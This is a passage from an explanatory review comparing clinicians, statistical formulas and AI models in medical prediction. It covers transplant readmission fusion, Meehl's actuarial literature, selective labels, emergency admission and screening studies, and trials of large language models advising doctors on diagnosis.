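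If that is the explanation, the clinicians' particular weights may not matter much. One could check by adding a different weighted sum of the same six inputs, with weights either random or fitted to actual readmissions, and seeing whether the AUC rises as much. Dean and colleagues report no such check, so we can't tell from their result whether the gain came from clinical intuition or from giving the boosted trees a weighted sum of the inputs.

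### Is the 2.4-point gain more than chance?

The test sets were small. Percentages in the first version of the paper (Orfanoudaki, Saghafian and colleagues, 2022), published before Dean became an author, imply 385 test patients, of whom 76 were readmitted. In a group of that size, the accuracy figures in the table would mean that the fusion made five more correct predictions than the algorithm (339 versus 334).

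Dean and colleagues give no confidence interval for the fusion or for its lead over the algorithm. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 84% measured on 385 such patients has a 95% interval of about 6 points either way. The lead can be estimated more precisely than either AUC because both models score the same patients, so their sampling errors tend to be correlated. But even if that correlation is 0.9, the interval for the lead is about 2.6 points either way, which includes zero. Averaging over five splits narrows the interval, but it is hard to calculate by how much because the splits share patients.

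The published measures of spread don't settle the matter. In a later version, Orfanoudaki and colleagues put the standard deviation across the five splits at 0.05 points for the algorithm and 0.16 for the fusion. With test sets this small, chance alone should make the results vary by two or three points between splits. The figures also fit badly with the 95% interval of 83.0% to 85.0% that the same version gives for the algorithm.

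The results for separate organs are a further reason for caution. For kidney patients, the first version reported that the fusion raised the AUC from 77.0% to 85.1%. In the next version, it rose only to 79.0%, although the figure for all patients had barely changed between the two versions. The latest version gives no fusion results for each organ.

The algorithm's own 84.0% also needs testing elsewhere, because Dean and colleagues tested their models only at the hospital where they trained them. The figure covers AUCs of 97.5% for liver patients, 77.0% for kidney patients and 66.8% for heart patients. The liver result is remarkably high for an outcome that depends on so much outside the hospital. *Timing Matters*, another team's study of kidney transplants, concluded that the ability to predict readmission "remains low".

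### Clinicians with the final say

The survey also tested the advised clinician, since participants gave a second answer after seeing the prediction of the original algorithm, not the fusion. The table compares their answers with the algorithm's score on the same cases.

| Group | Assessments | AUC before advice | AUC after advice | Algorithm alone | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 125 | 55.0% | 61.2% | 88.6% | 36% |
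| Transplant specialists | 47 | 64.8% | 87.7% | 73.9% | 54% |
| Endocrinology staff | 78 | 50.9% | 52.2% | 93.7% | 26% |
| Doctors | 75 | 59.3% | 64.4% | 88.2% | 43% |
| Advanced practice providers | 50 | 48.3% | 56.5% | 90.5% | 26% |

Advice improved every group's answers, but only the transplant specialists did better than the algorithm. Clinicians as a whole gained 6 points and still finished 27 points below it, which is augmentation without synergy. They would have done much better by accepting the algorithm's prediction every time. The fusion seems to have avoided this shortfall because a formula, rather than a clinician, set the weight given to clinical judgement. However, the study does not report the fusion's AUC on the surveyed cases, so it does not compare the fusion directly with advised clinicians.

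*Weight of advice*, in the last column, measures how far people move towards a recommendation:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (algorithm's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a clinician first estimates a risk of 35%, sees that the algorithm estimates 75%, and settles on 55%. She has moved 20 of the 40 percentage points between the two estimates, so she gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 50%. The weight would be 0% if she ignored the advice and 100% if she adopted it fully. The measure is undefined when the clinician's first estimate already matches the algorithm's, so the researchers left out those cases, which were about one in seven.

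Dean and colleagues conclude from the low weights that aversion to algorithms kept clinicians from doing better. That is plausible, given how much more accurate the algorithm was. But an average weight doesn't show whether clinicians took the advice in the right cases. A clinician who always moves halfway toward the recommendation has the same average as one who fully adopts half the recommendations and ignores the rest, and the second could be choosing which to adopt well or badly. Advanced practice providers gave the advice less weight than doctors did, yet their AUC rose more.

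Extreme weights are even harder to interpret, because they don't mean that the clinician trusted the algorithm more. A clinician who starts at 25%, sees 35% and moves to 45% has gone past the advice, which gives a weight of 200%. A weight below −100% means the clinician moved away from the advice by more than the original gap. In the same version, Orfanoudaki and colleagues report that the AUC rose by 30 points where the weight was above 100% or below −100%, compared with 8.6 points elsewhere. They nevertheless take this as a sign that less aversion leads to better answers.

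The advice did make clinicians more consistent. Agreement among those who assessed the same patient rose from 0.13 to 0.35 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But people who all move towards the same number will agree more whether or not it is right.

Clinicians also disagreed with the algorithm in unhelpful directions. Before seeing its prediction, they gave a higher risk than it did in 62% of assessments of patients who stayed out of hospital, but in only 29% of assessments of patients who returned. This is partly because an accurate algorithm gives high scores to patients who return, which leaves clinicians less room to give a higher one. Dean and colleagues see an advantage over the algorithm in the minority of returning patients for whom clinicians gave the higher risk. But such cases would occur even if clinicians were guessing, and to use them, someone would have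 to know in advance which ones they were.

### The transplant specialists

The specialists' results are the study's best evidence for leaving the final decision to a clinician. The specialists scored 64.8% alone and the algorithm scored 73.9% on their cases, but the two together showed synergy, scoring 87.7%. Perhaps the specialists knew enough about transplants to tell when the algorithm was wrong.

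However, the evidence is limited, because the result comes from 47 assessments by at most 12 people. Across the whole survey, 24 of the 125 assessments were of patients who returned. At a similar rate, about nine of the specialists' 47 assessments would be of such patients. The 95% interval around 87.7% would then extend roughly 15 points either way and include the algorithm's score. Dean and colleagues report that every difference between the algorithm and a group of clinicians was significant at *p* < 0.001, which is hard to reconcile with so few cases.

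The improvement is also suspiciously large. If the specialists and the algorithm made independent errors, and their scores followed bell curves, the best possible weighting of the two would reach an AUC of about 77%. Reaching 88% would require their errors to offset each other unusually well. That can happen, but chance is a simpler explanation when so few patients were readmitted.

The table also cannot show that specialists use advice better than endocrinology staff, because specialists assessed only patients who had received the organ they specialised in, while endocrinology staff assessed all three kinds. The endocrinology staff had much better advice, with an AUC of 93.7%, but still performed close to chance. A larger survey that gave both groups the same patients could show whether specialist knowledge accounts for the difference.

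### Simulated doctors advised by the fusion

A hospital could also show the fusion's prediction to a clinician and let the clinician decide. Dean and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how well this would work. They fitted another linear formula, this time to the survey's second answers, with the algorithm's prediction as an input. In this formula, each 10-point rise in the predicted risk raises the clinician's estimate by about 2.5 points. They then generated artificial clinicians with realistic roles and years of experience, and replaced the algorithm's prediction in the formula with the fusion's.

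On test patients outside the survey, the fusion alone had an AUC of 83.6% and the original algorithm 81.6%. With the fusion's advice, the simulated doctors' AUC rose from 55.4% to 73.5%, and the simulated advanced practice providers' rose from 50.8% to 71.8%. Giving the simulated clinicians the final say therefore lowered the AUC by 10 to 12 points compared with using the fusion's output directly, and put it below the original algorithm's.

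These figures may overstate how well real clinicians would do. The formula gives the advice the same weight every time, whereas people weigh it inconsistently. In the survey, real doctors scored only 64.4% with advice from an algorithm that scored 88.2% on the same cases. The simulated doctors scored 9 points higher than the real ones with weaker advice, though on different patients. The simulation also assumes that clinicians would treat the fusion's predictions as they treated the algorithm's. They might trust the fusion more if they knew it took account of their colleagues' judgement. The researchers hope for this benefit, among others, but nobody in the survey saw the fusion's output.

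### The savings estimate

In the abstract of the paper's first version, dated December 2022, Orfanoudaki and colleagues estimated that the fusion could cut readmissions by 26.4%. They estimated that this would save up to $770,000 a year at the hospital and up to $67 million across the United States.

The 26.4% came from changing numbers in patients' records. The researchers took the quarter of test patients with a predicted risk above 30% and replaced their glucose readings from the last day with the group's average, as if an extra day of insulin treatment had brought them under control. When they reran the model, the average predicted risk across all patients was 16.9%, against an actual readmission rate of 23.0%. They counted the difference as readmissions prevented.

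That step assumes that abnormal glucose causes the readmissions it helps to predict. Poor glucose control may instead be a sign of infection or generally poor health, and insulin would not remove those risks. The calculation also assumes that doctors can fully control glucose within a day, that nothing else about the patient changes and that every flagged patient gets the treatment.

The survey casts doubt on the last assumption. When asked what they would change if they knew a patient was at high risk, clinicians answered "nothing" in 40% of cases. They proposed better glucose control in 24%, and a longer stay in only four of the 125 assessments.

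The savings estimates are based on a cost of $27,000 per readmission and $3,422 per extra day in hospital. With the extra day included, the hospital would save about $464,000 a year. The $770,000 figure applies only if glucose control needs no extra day. If clinicians ignored 40% of the recommendations, the saving fell to $278,000. Orfanoudaki and colleagues attribute these savings to "our algorithm" and give no separate estimate for the algorithm without the clinicians' input, so the savings do not show how much combining the two adds.

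In their later version, Orfanoudaki and colleagues dropped the 26.4% and the national figure, and said they were not estimating a causal effect on patients' health. Their new calculation, which the latest version keeps, starts with the number of flagged patients who would otherwise be readmitted. They multiply this by the share of readmissions that an intervention prevents and by $27,000, then subtract the cost of treating everyone flagged, at $2,000 to $4,000 each. They tried prevention rates of 25%, 50% and 75%, and found that advice from the fusion could bring large gains even at 50%.

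The result depends largely on the assumed prevention rate. If each intervention costs $3,000 and prevents half of readmissions, the hospital breaks even when 22% of the flagged patients would otherwise have been readmitted. That is about the readmission rate among all transplant patients, so treating everyone would roughly pay for itself without any prediction. If the intervention prevents only a quarter of readmissions, the break-even share rises to 44%, and the hospital needs a good way to choose patients.

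The new comparison is between unaided clinicians and simulated clinicians advised by the fusion. It leaves out the algorithm alone and clinicians advised by the ordinary algorithm, either of which might save as much or more. The savings also depend heavily on the prevention rate, which is still a guess because Dean and colleagues did not treat any patient on the fusion's advice.

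## Other comparisons on past patients' records

Dean and colleagues' transplant study used a method that dates from the 1920s. Researchers take people whose outcomes are already on file and check whether an expert or a formula predicts those outcomes better.

### Formulas against judgement since 1954

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected the early comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that there were about 20, and that the formula did at least as well as the experts in all of them. Meehl had originally counted one comparison in the experts' favor, but its statistics turned out to be inflated.

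In this literature, "clinical" and "mechanical" describe how someone combines the facts of a case. A person makes a clinical prediction in their head, perhaps after talking to colleagues. A mechanical prediction comes from any procedure that always gives the same answer for the same data, such as a regression equation, a table of past rates or a count of favourable signs. The "clinicians" therefore include parole boards and admissions committees, and a mechanical method can use clinicians' own observations. A 1941 study by Wittman used a scale to predict the results of electroshock therapy in patients with schizophrenia. The scale added up 30 items, some of them highly interpretive, rated from the patients' social history and psychiatric examination. The figures that Grove and Meehl reproduce imply that the scale was right for about 81% of 343 patients, and the psychiatric staff for about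 45%.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl brought the argument to a wider audience in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, a 1989 review in *Science*. By then, formulas had matched or beaten experts in virtually all of nearly 100 comparisons in the social sciences. The review also considered experts who see the formula's answer and may overrule it. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Dawes and colleagues accepted this, but concluded that experts find too many such exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones and make the expert and formula together less accurate than the formula alone.

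The largest count from this period covers 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Grove and Meehl counted a study as favouring the algorithm or the clinician only if the gap in accuracy was at least as big as that between 50% and 60% correct.

| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| Formula clearly better | 64 |
| About equal | 64 |
| Clinician clearly better | 8 |

In the full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues estimated that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians in 6% to 16%.

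The clinicians had an advantage in most of these studies because they saw all the information used in the formula and more. No study gave the formula extra information. The eight studies that clinicians won have nothing obvious in common, and Grove and Meehl attribute them to chance and the clinicians' additional information. The tally is only indirect evidence about medical care, since it mixes medical diagnoses with parole violations, success in training and the bankruptcy of firms. Grove and Meehl would also count the 64 ties in favour of formulas because formulas usually cost less, but a hospital that already employs the doctors might not count them that way.

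The tally has no column for combinations of formula and clinician. Grove and Meehl reject the reply that good practitioners "use both", arguing that when a formula and a committee disagree about an applicant, somebody has to choose between them. This is a fair objection to a vague compromise, but it doesn't apply to statistical fusion, where a formula settles the disagreement.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

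The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of, from 1928, tested predictions of which prisoners would succeed on parole. It could include only prisoners who had been released, since nobody knows how the others would have done on parole. Medical records have similar gaps. A hospital usually learns whether a patient has a blocked coronary artery only if a doctor orders a test. In both cases, past decisions determine which outcomes are recorded, a problem known as *selective labels*.

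Suppose, with invented numbers, that an algorithm classes 100 patients as high-risk, and that doctors tested 50 of them and found a blockage in 20. The records don't show how many of the 50 untested patients had a blockage. If they were just like the tested patients, 20 of them did, and the doctors missed all 20. But the doctors may have skipped the test because these patients looked well, or because their chests hurt only when pressed, and perhaps only two had a blockage. The total could be anywhere from 20 to 70 of the 100 patients, so the algorithm's warnings could be mostly right or mostly wrong.

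Needless tests are easier to identify, because every tested patient has a result. If doctors tested 100 patients the algorithm rated as low risk and found one blockage, the other 99 tests found nothing, whatever the doctors had noticed about those patients.

Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer used this difference in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022). They trained a model to predict heart attack in emergency patients and looked for cases where doctors' testing decisions did not match the predicted risk. They checked what the tests found in tested patients, and which untested patients later had a heart attack or other serious heart trouble, or died. If doctors had skipped tests on high-risk patients because they could see that those patients were fine, few of them should have come to harm.

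They also used a natural experiment. Staff on some emergency shifts order more tests than staff on others, and patients do not choose their shift, so similar patients have different chances of being tested depending on when they arrive. If patients who arrive on high-testing shifts do better, the additional tests are probably finding disease that staff on other shifts miss.

Doctors tested many patients at predictably low risk and left others at predictably high risk untested, some of whom went on to have heart attacks or die. On shifts with more testing, high-risk patients were less likely to die, while low-risk patients gained nothing. A hospital that simply told its doctors to order fewer tests would therefore risk losing useful ones. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain.

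The natural experiment depends on the shifts being alike apart from how often their staff order tests. If the staff who order more tests also treat patients better, the tests do not explain all of the difference in patients' outcomes. No doctor or patient in the study used the algorithm, so the benefit of acting on its predictions is an inference, although a well-supported one.

### Admitting patients with bleeding in the gut

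The bleeding study by Alur and colleagues is about a different emergency decision, whether to admit a patient or send them home. It covers 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals in one American health system between 2014 and 2018. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine items, including blood pressure and haemoglobin. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

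The researchers treated admission as a prediction that the patient would have a bad outcome. They counted three events as bad outcomes: an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of patients had a bad outcome.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
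| Score above 0 | 88% | 99% | 19% | 53% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% | 66% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

Accuracy is a poor guide here because the most accurate rule, admitting only patients who score above 7 (last row), would send home 27% of the patients who had a bad outcome. It is best to compare physicians and the score at equal sensitivity. With a cut-off of 0, the score matches the physicians' 99% sensitivity and would send home slightly fewer of the patients who could have gone home.

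The physicians' sensitivity is somewhat overstated because the problem of selective labels partly remains. A patient sent home cannot have an urgent procedure in hospital, so a decision to discharge can be counted as wrong only if the patient dies or is readmitted. Emergency doctors may also have known the score, a standard tool, so the first row may not reflect the clinician's judgment alone.

Alur and colleagues tested whether physicians' decisions contained information that a simple model could not get from the record. They used the seven groups of patients whom shallow decision trees could not separate further, fitting their formulas on 2,893 patients and testing them on the remaining 724. Predicting the average risk in each group gave a mean squared error of 0.144. Adding whether the physician had admitted the patient lowered it to 0.136. Giving all patients the same 42% risk would have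 an error of about 0.244, so the recorded data reduced the error by about 0.100 and the physicians' decisions reduced it by another 0.008.

Alur and colleagues do not count this as a significant improvement. The 95% intervals are 0.121 to 0.154 with the physicians' decisions and 0.128 to 0.161 without them. As with the transplant models, both versions were tested on the same patients, so overlapping intervals do not rule out a small but real gain.

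Physicians' judgement added the most information in group 4. In the highest-risk group, where the predicted chance of a bad outcome was at least 90%, physicians admitted every patient, so their decisions gave no way to distinguish one patient from another.

This suggests automating some decisions and leaving the rest to physicians. For each group, a hospital could admit everyone, discharge everyone or let physicians decide. One of the 2,187 possible rules leaves only group 4 to physicians and settles the other 86% of decisions automatically. On the held-out patients, it caught 97.4% of bad outcomes, against 99.7% for physicians, and admitted 53.6% of the patients who did not need admission, against 77.0%. Compared with physicians, it made roughly 100 fewer needless admissions and missed seven more patients. Alur and colleagues warn that the rule may be unsuitable for real use, because guidelines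 call for a sensitivity of at least 99%.

The rule is also hardly better than the score by itself. Admitting everyone who scores above 2 has a sensitivity of 97% and needlessly admits 57%, with no physician involved. The researchers also compared all 2,187 rules on the same 724 patients, so the ones that stand out probably did well partly by luck. The physicians did seem to know something that the record lacked, but in this setting adding it to a formula or a rule helped little.

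### Which doctors would an algorithm replace?

The first row of the bleeding table pools physicians, which can make them look worse than any individual physician is. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*.

An algorithm with an adjustable cut-off can catch more ill patients by accepting more false alarms. Suppose its sensitivity is the square root of its false-alarm rate, so that it catches 20% of ill patients when it wrongly flags 4% of healthy ones, and 80% when it wrongly flags 64%. One doctor flags few people, with a sensitivity of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 4%. Another flags most people, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 64%. Each doctor does as well as the algorithm does at the same false-alarm rate. Their average sensitivity is 50% and their average false-alarm rate is 34%. At a false-alarm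 rate of 34%, the algorithm has a sensitivity of 58%, so averaging makes the doctors look 8 percentage points worse than the algorithm.

This happens because each further increase in false alarms brings a smaller gain in sensitivity, so a point midway between two points on the algorithm's curve always lies below the curve (Jensen's inequality). Many claims that an algorithm outperforms doctors rest on an average that lies below the algorithm's curve, and Feng and colleagues say that researchers have largely overlooked the problem.

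They avoided it by assessing doctors one at a time. Their data come from free health checks that China offers to couples planning to have a child. The records show whether the doctor thought a pregnancy would be risky and whether the birth was abnormal. After cleaning, the data covered 1.1 million couples, 5.4% of whom had an abnormal birth. The researchers kept the 584 doctors who had each assessed more than 300 couples, and trained a random forest, which pools the predictions of many decision trees.

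Neither the doctors nor the algorithm predicted abnormal births well. The algorithm's AUC was 69%. The doctors together flagged 22.6% of couples who went on to have an abnormal birth and 20.7% of those who did not, which is barely better than chance. Their cut-offs varied so much that some flagged nearly every couple and others almost none. Averaging across doctors is most misleading when cut-offs differ this widely.

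A doctor's true error rates are uncertain, since even 300 couples include only about 16 abnormal births. Feng and colleagues therefore required strong evidence before replacing a doctor with the algorithm. They used each doctor's record to simulate the range of true rates the doctor might have. They replaced the doctor if a single cut-off for the algorithm had at least a 95% chance of being at least as good on both sensitivity and false alarms. This Bayesian test replaced 269 doctors (46.1%). A more conservative version drew a 95% confidence region around each doctor's observed rates and required one cut-off to beat every point in it. This version replaced 175 doctors (30.0%).

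When the 269 doctors were replaced and the others still decided for their own patients, sensitivity rose from 22.6% to 33.2% and false alarms fell from 20.7% to 18.6%. For every 10,000 couples, that is about 57 more correct warnings and 200 fewer false ones. This way of dividing cases is unusual because it depends on the doctor rather than the patient. A version that instead replaced only the decisions a doctor was likely to get wrong was not clearly better.

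The share of doctors replaced depends heavily on the burden of proof. When Feng and colleagues reversed it, keeping a doctor only on strong evidence that he or she outperformed the algorithm, they kept only six or seven of the 584. For about half of the doctors, then, the records did not provide strong evidence either way. Doctors with more patients were more likely to be replaced, but largely because there was more evidence about them. No mixture of doctors and algorithm beat the algorithm's curve, so the result is augmentation without synergy.

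The records may also make doctors whose warnings work look less accurate than they are. A couple warned that a pregnancy is risky might treat an infection first and then have a healthy baby, and the warning would be counted as a false alarm. If the warning persuades them not to conceive, they are missing from the data, which include only couples with a pregnancy outcome. The test also assumes that each doctor uses one risk cut-off for all patients. A doctor who sensibly lowers the cut-off when missing a problem would be especially harmful can look less accurate than a colleague who uses the same cut-off for everyone.

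### Several ways to combine readings of a chest X-ray

*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues, 2023) compared several centaurs on the same cases. The task was to spot signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a dangerous lung condition that doctors often miss, on 414 chest X-rays from 115 patients at the University of Michigan. Nine physicians had rated the X-rays from 1 (certainly absent) to 8 (certainly present), and the researchers converted the AI's estimated probability to the same scale. Ratings near the middle counted as unsure.

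| How the decision is made | Accuracy | Physician readings per 100 X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 80.8% | 100 |
| AI alone | 84.7% | 0 |
| Physician decides, AI if the physician is unsure | 82.4% | 100 |
| AI decides, physician if the AI is unsure | 86.9% | 21 |
| Simple average of the two ratings | 86.0% | 100 |
| Weighted average | 87.1% | 100 |
| Physician decides, second physician if the AI disagrees | 87.1% | 123 |

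The two averages are statistical fusion, and the weighted one usually gave the physician a weight of 0.3 and the AI 0.7. Passing on unsure cases is a division of cases. It worked much better when the AI went first, because the AI's confidence was a better guide to its own errors. The AI was unsure about 20.8% of the X-rays, and on those it was right 59.6% of the time and physicians 69.8%. By the override formula, handing them to physicians should raise accuracy from 84.7% to 84.7 + 0.208 × (69.8 − 59.6) = 86.8%, almost exactly the observed result. Physicians were unsure about only 5.6% of the X-rays, so passing those to the AI made little difference, even though the AI was right on 79.4% of them and physicians on 62.6%.

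The best combinations slightly outperformed both the physicians and the AI, which is synergy. The AI-first rule beat the AI alone by about nine X-rays in 414, and the 95% intervals (83.5% to 90.3% and 80.6% to 88.7%) overlap widely. The reference standard was the majority view of the other physicians, who had also seen clinical information. As in the collapsed-lung study, this may have favoured the physicians over the AI.

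Physicians may save less time than the table suggests. They also look at these X-rays for other reasons, such as checking the position of a breathing tube, so they would still have to open many of the images for which the AI had made the decision. The physicians in the study also rated their certainty without knowing that an unsure answer might go to an AI. Farzaneh and colleagues note that they might have rated it differently had they known, which would change the results of any rule that depends on those ratings.

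### What a patient's file leaves out

Past records allow larger comparisons than all but a few experiments could, such as one covering more than half a million couples seen by 584 doctors. Most of the decisions were real, made under the usual pressures and with the usual consequences, and the outcomes are often births, deaths and procedures rather than experts' opinions of a written case.

Patient records rarely show why a doctor made a decision. A doctor might admit a patient with a low bleeding score because the patient looked grey and confused, because the patient lived alone, or out of caution, and the record can look the same in all three cases. Alur and colleagues' method can detect that admission decisions carry information about outcomes, but not what the doctors noticed, so a hospital cannot tell whether to keep asking its doctors or just record one more item. A yes-or-no decision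 also doesn't show how sure the doctor was. A fusion formula needs that information, which the X-ray study had only because the researchers asked physicians to rate their certainty.

Past patients' records also can't show how doctors would respond to an algorithm's advice. Mullainathan and Obermeyer, Feng and colleagues, and Farzaneh and colleagues all compared or combined decisions that doctors had made without seeing the algorithm's output. A doctor who sees a low risk score might stop looking for the detail that would have justified overriding it, or look harder. Researchers can find out only by showing doctors the output and observing what they do.

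## Experiments with written cases and simulated patients

Researchers can give doctors the same case with and without an algorithm's output. Most of these experiments use *vignettes*, which are written patient cases edited for a test, or simulated patients played by an actor or a computer. The algorithm is usually a large language model (LLM), software such as GPT-4 that reads and writes ordinary text. No real patient is at risk, so researchers can also let the software decide alone. They avoid the problem of selective labels because they already know the right answer to every case.

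### Three trials of all three modes

Many of these experiments leave out one of the three modes, but three well-known trials include them all. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested diagnosis. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) tested management, meaning decisions about tests and treatment. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested diagnosis on much harder cases than the 2024 trial. In all three, the clinicians working alone could use ordinary reference materials, such as Google and the medical site UpToDate.

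| Trial | Physicians and cases | Model | Clinician alone | Advised clinician | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (2024) | 50 physicians, 6 vignettes | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues (2025) | 92 physicians, 5 vignettes | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues | 20 physicians, 302 published cases | AMIE, built on PaLM 2 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

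GPT-4 and PaLM 2 both came out in 2023, so these results are for old models. Advice clearly helped clinicians in the second and third trials, which is augmentation. Advised clinicians didn't score higher than the AI alone in any of the three trials, so there is no sign of synergy. The percentages can't be compared between rows because they measure different things.

In the 2024 trial, the physicians had an hour to complete as many of the six vignettes as they could. For each, they named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each one, chose the most likely and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who did not know where an answer came from gave points for every part, so a score of 76% is the share of points earned, not the share of cases diagnosed correctly. On the final diagnosis alone, physicians with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of a better answer than those without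 it, but the 95% interval, from 0.7 to 2.8, is too wide to settle whether its advice helped. The interval for the difference in overall score runs from a loss of 4 percentage points with GPT-4 to a gain of 8.

The researchers got the 92% for the AI alone by refining a prompt, pasting in each vignette with its questions and running it three times. The physicians had to write their own prompts without any training, and 9 of the 25 who were given GPT-4 had used it at most once before. Some of the gap between 76% and 92% may therefore come from differences in prompting skill, but the trial did not test this or any other explanation. The estimate for the AI is also based on only six cases, and its lead over unaided physicians could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

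The management trial used cases with no single right answer. One concerned a 72-year-old who developed an irregular heartbeat after gallbladder surgery. The physician had to choose the first tests, decide about blood thinners and plan the follow-up. A panel of five experts wrote the marking scheme for each case and gave points for any answer they thought reasonable, so scores of around 40% are not failing grades. The study team again prompted the AI when it worked alone, this time running each case five times.

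This scheme did not penalize wrong answers, so it rewarded thoroughness, and LLMs easily produce long answers. Scores rose by about 0.3 points for every 100 characters written. After the researchers adjusted for length, the gain from GPT-4's advice fell from 6.5 points to 3.7, with an interval from 0.7 to 6.7, so perhaps half of the improvement came from writing more. In a separate rating of possible harm, the reviewer judged that 7.7% of the responses written with GPT-4 could lead to severe harm or death, against 7.5% of the others.

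The estimate of the small difference between advised clinicians and GPT-4 alone is also imprecise. Its interval runs from 9 points worse to 7 points better for the physicians, so the trial could have missed a modest amount of synergy.

McDuff and colleagues took their cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), which regularly publishes difficult diagnoses to challenge expert physicians. Two internists read each case and wrote a list of up to ten diagnoses without aids. One then revised the list using search engines and other references. The other could also use AMIE, a Google model trained further on medical material. A specialist checked whether the right diagnosis was anywhere on each list.

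Before any help, clinicians' lists included the right diagnosis about a third of the time. The 44.4% in the table is for clinicians who had used search, and is a fairer comparison with the AI than the unaided figure. Clinicians added the right diagnosis to 73 lists and dropped it from 11 after seeing AMIE's advice, compared with 37 and 12 after using search.

Differences in prompting explain little of the gap between AMIE and the clinicians who used it. The clinicians' screen already contained the case text and a suggestion to begin by asking for the ten most likely diagnoses, much as the researchers did when they ran the model alone. The clinicians also had the advantage of seeing images and tables that AMIE could not.

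Counting a case as a success when the right diagnosis appears anywhere in a list of ten is generous, though. AMIE put the right diagnosis first in 29% of cases, clinicians with AMIE in 25%, and clinicians with search in 24%. On this stricter measure, AMIE helped clinicians hardly more than a search engine did. A longer list can still help a doctor who would otherwise not have thought of the disease, as long as the extra possibilities don't lead to many needless tests.

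### Newer models against clinicians

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer OpenAI model, o1-preview, on the vignettes from both Goh trials. Its median score was 97% on diagnosis and 89% on management. On the management cases, the median had been 42% for GPT-4 alone, 41% for physicians using GPT-4 and 34% for physicians with ordinary references. The newer model alone therefore scored well above physicians using GPT-4, whereas GPT-4 alone had roughly tied with them. The study did not test physicians using o1-preview, so it does not show how much of the model's advantage they would gain from its help.

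The improvement on diagnosis is less certain because o1-preview answered only six cases, once each. It scored about 20 points higher than physicians using ordinary references, but the interval around that difference just includes zero.

The same paper also reports results on 20 virtual patient encounters from an NEJM teaching course. Two physicians marked how well each answer set out its reasoning. They gave a perfect mark to 78 of the model's 80 answers and to 28 of 80 from attending physicians, who have completed their training. But the model was not significantly better than the attending physicians at listing the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss when a patient first arrives. Listing those diagnoses probably matters more for patients than how well the reasoning is set out.

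The most realistic part of the study used the records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Two attending physicians and o1, the full version of the model, each gave up to five possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's visit. Two other physicians judged the lists without knowing the source, and in most cases they could not tell whether a human had written them. The table shows how often a list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it.

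| Stage of the visit | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, the model was right about 51 patients, and the two physicians were right about 42 and 38. By the time of admission, the model was right about only two more patients than the better physician. Two doctors are too few to represent the profession, and their scores differed by 5 to 9 points. They were also specialists in internal medicine rather than emergency medicine, and they worked from the records without meeting the patients. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the doctors who were treating these patients.

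Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, made a related point in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* (2026). The press release said the AI had beaten doctors at emergency room decisions, but the task was to list possible diagnoses for a second opinion. Brodeur and colleagues accept that emergency staff mostly have to decide how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and whether to admit. Since the third stage was admission, the sample also seems to exclude patients the hospital sent home. The sample therefore can't show whether the model would have discharged anyone in danger, which was the main worry with the chest pain scores.

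Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports a much larger gap between physicians and a system called MAI-DxO, which the company also described in *Science* that October. The system was right on 83% of very hard NEJM cases, and physicians on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right on 80% and physicians on 47%.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) turned 304 NEJM cases into step-by-step encounters in which the doctor or the software has to ask for information, choose tests and judge when there is enough evidence to name a diagnosis. MAI-DxO has an LLM act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, debate them and weigh each test's expected value against its cost.

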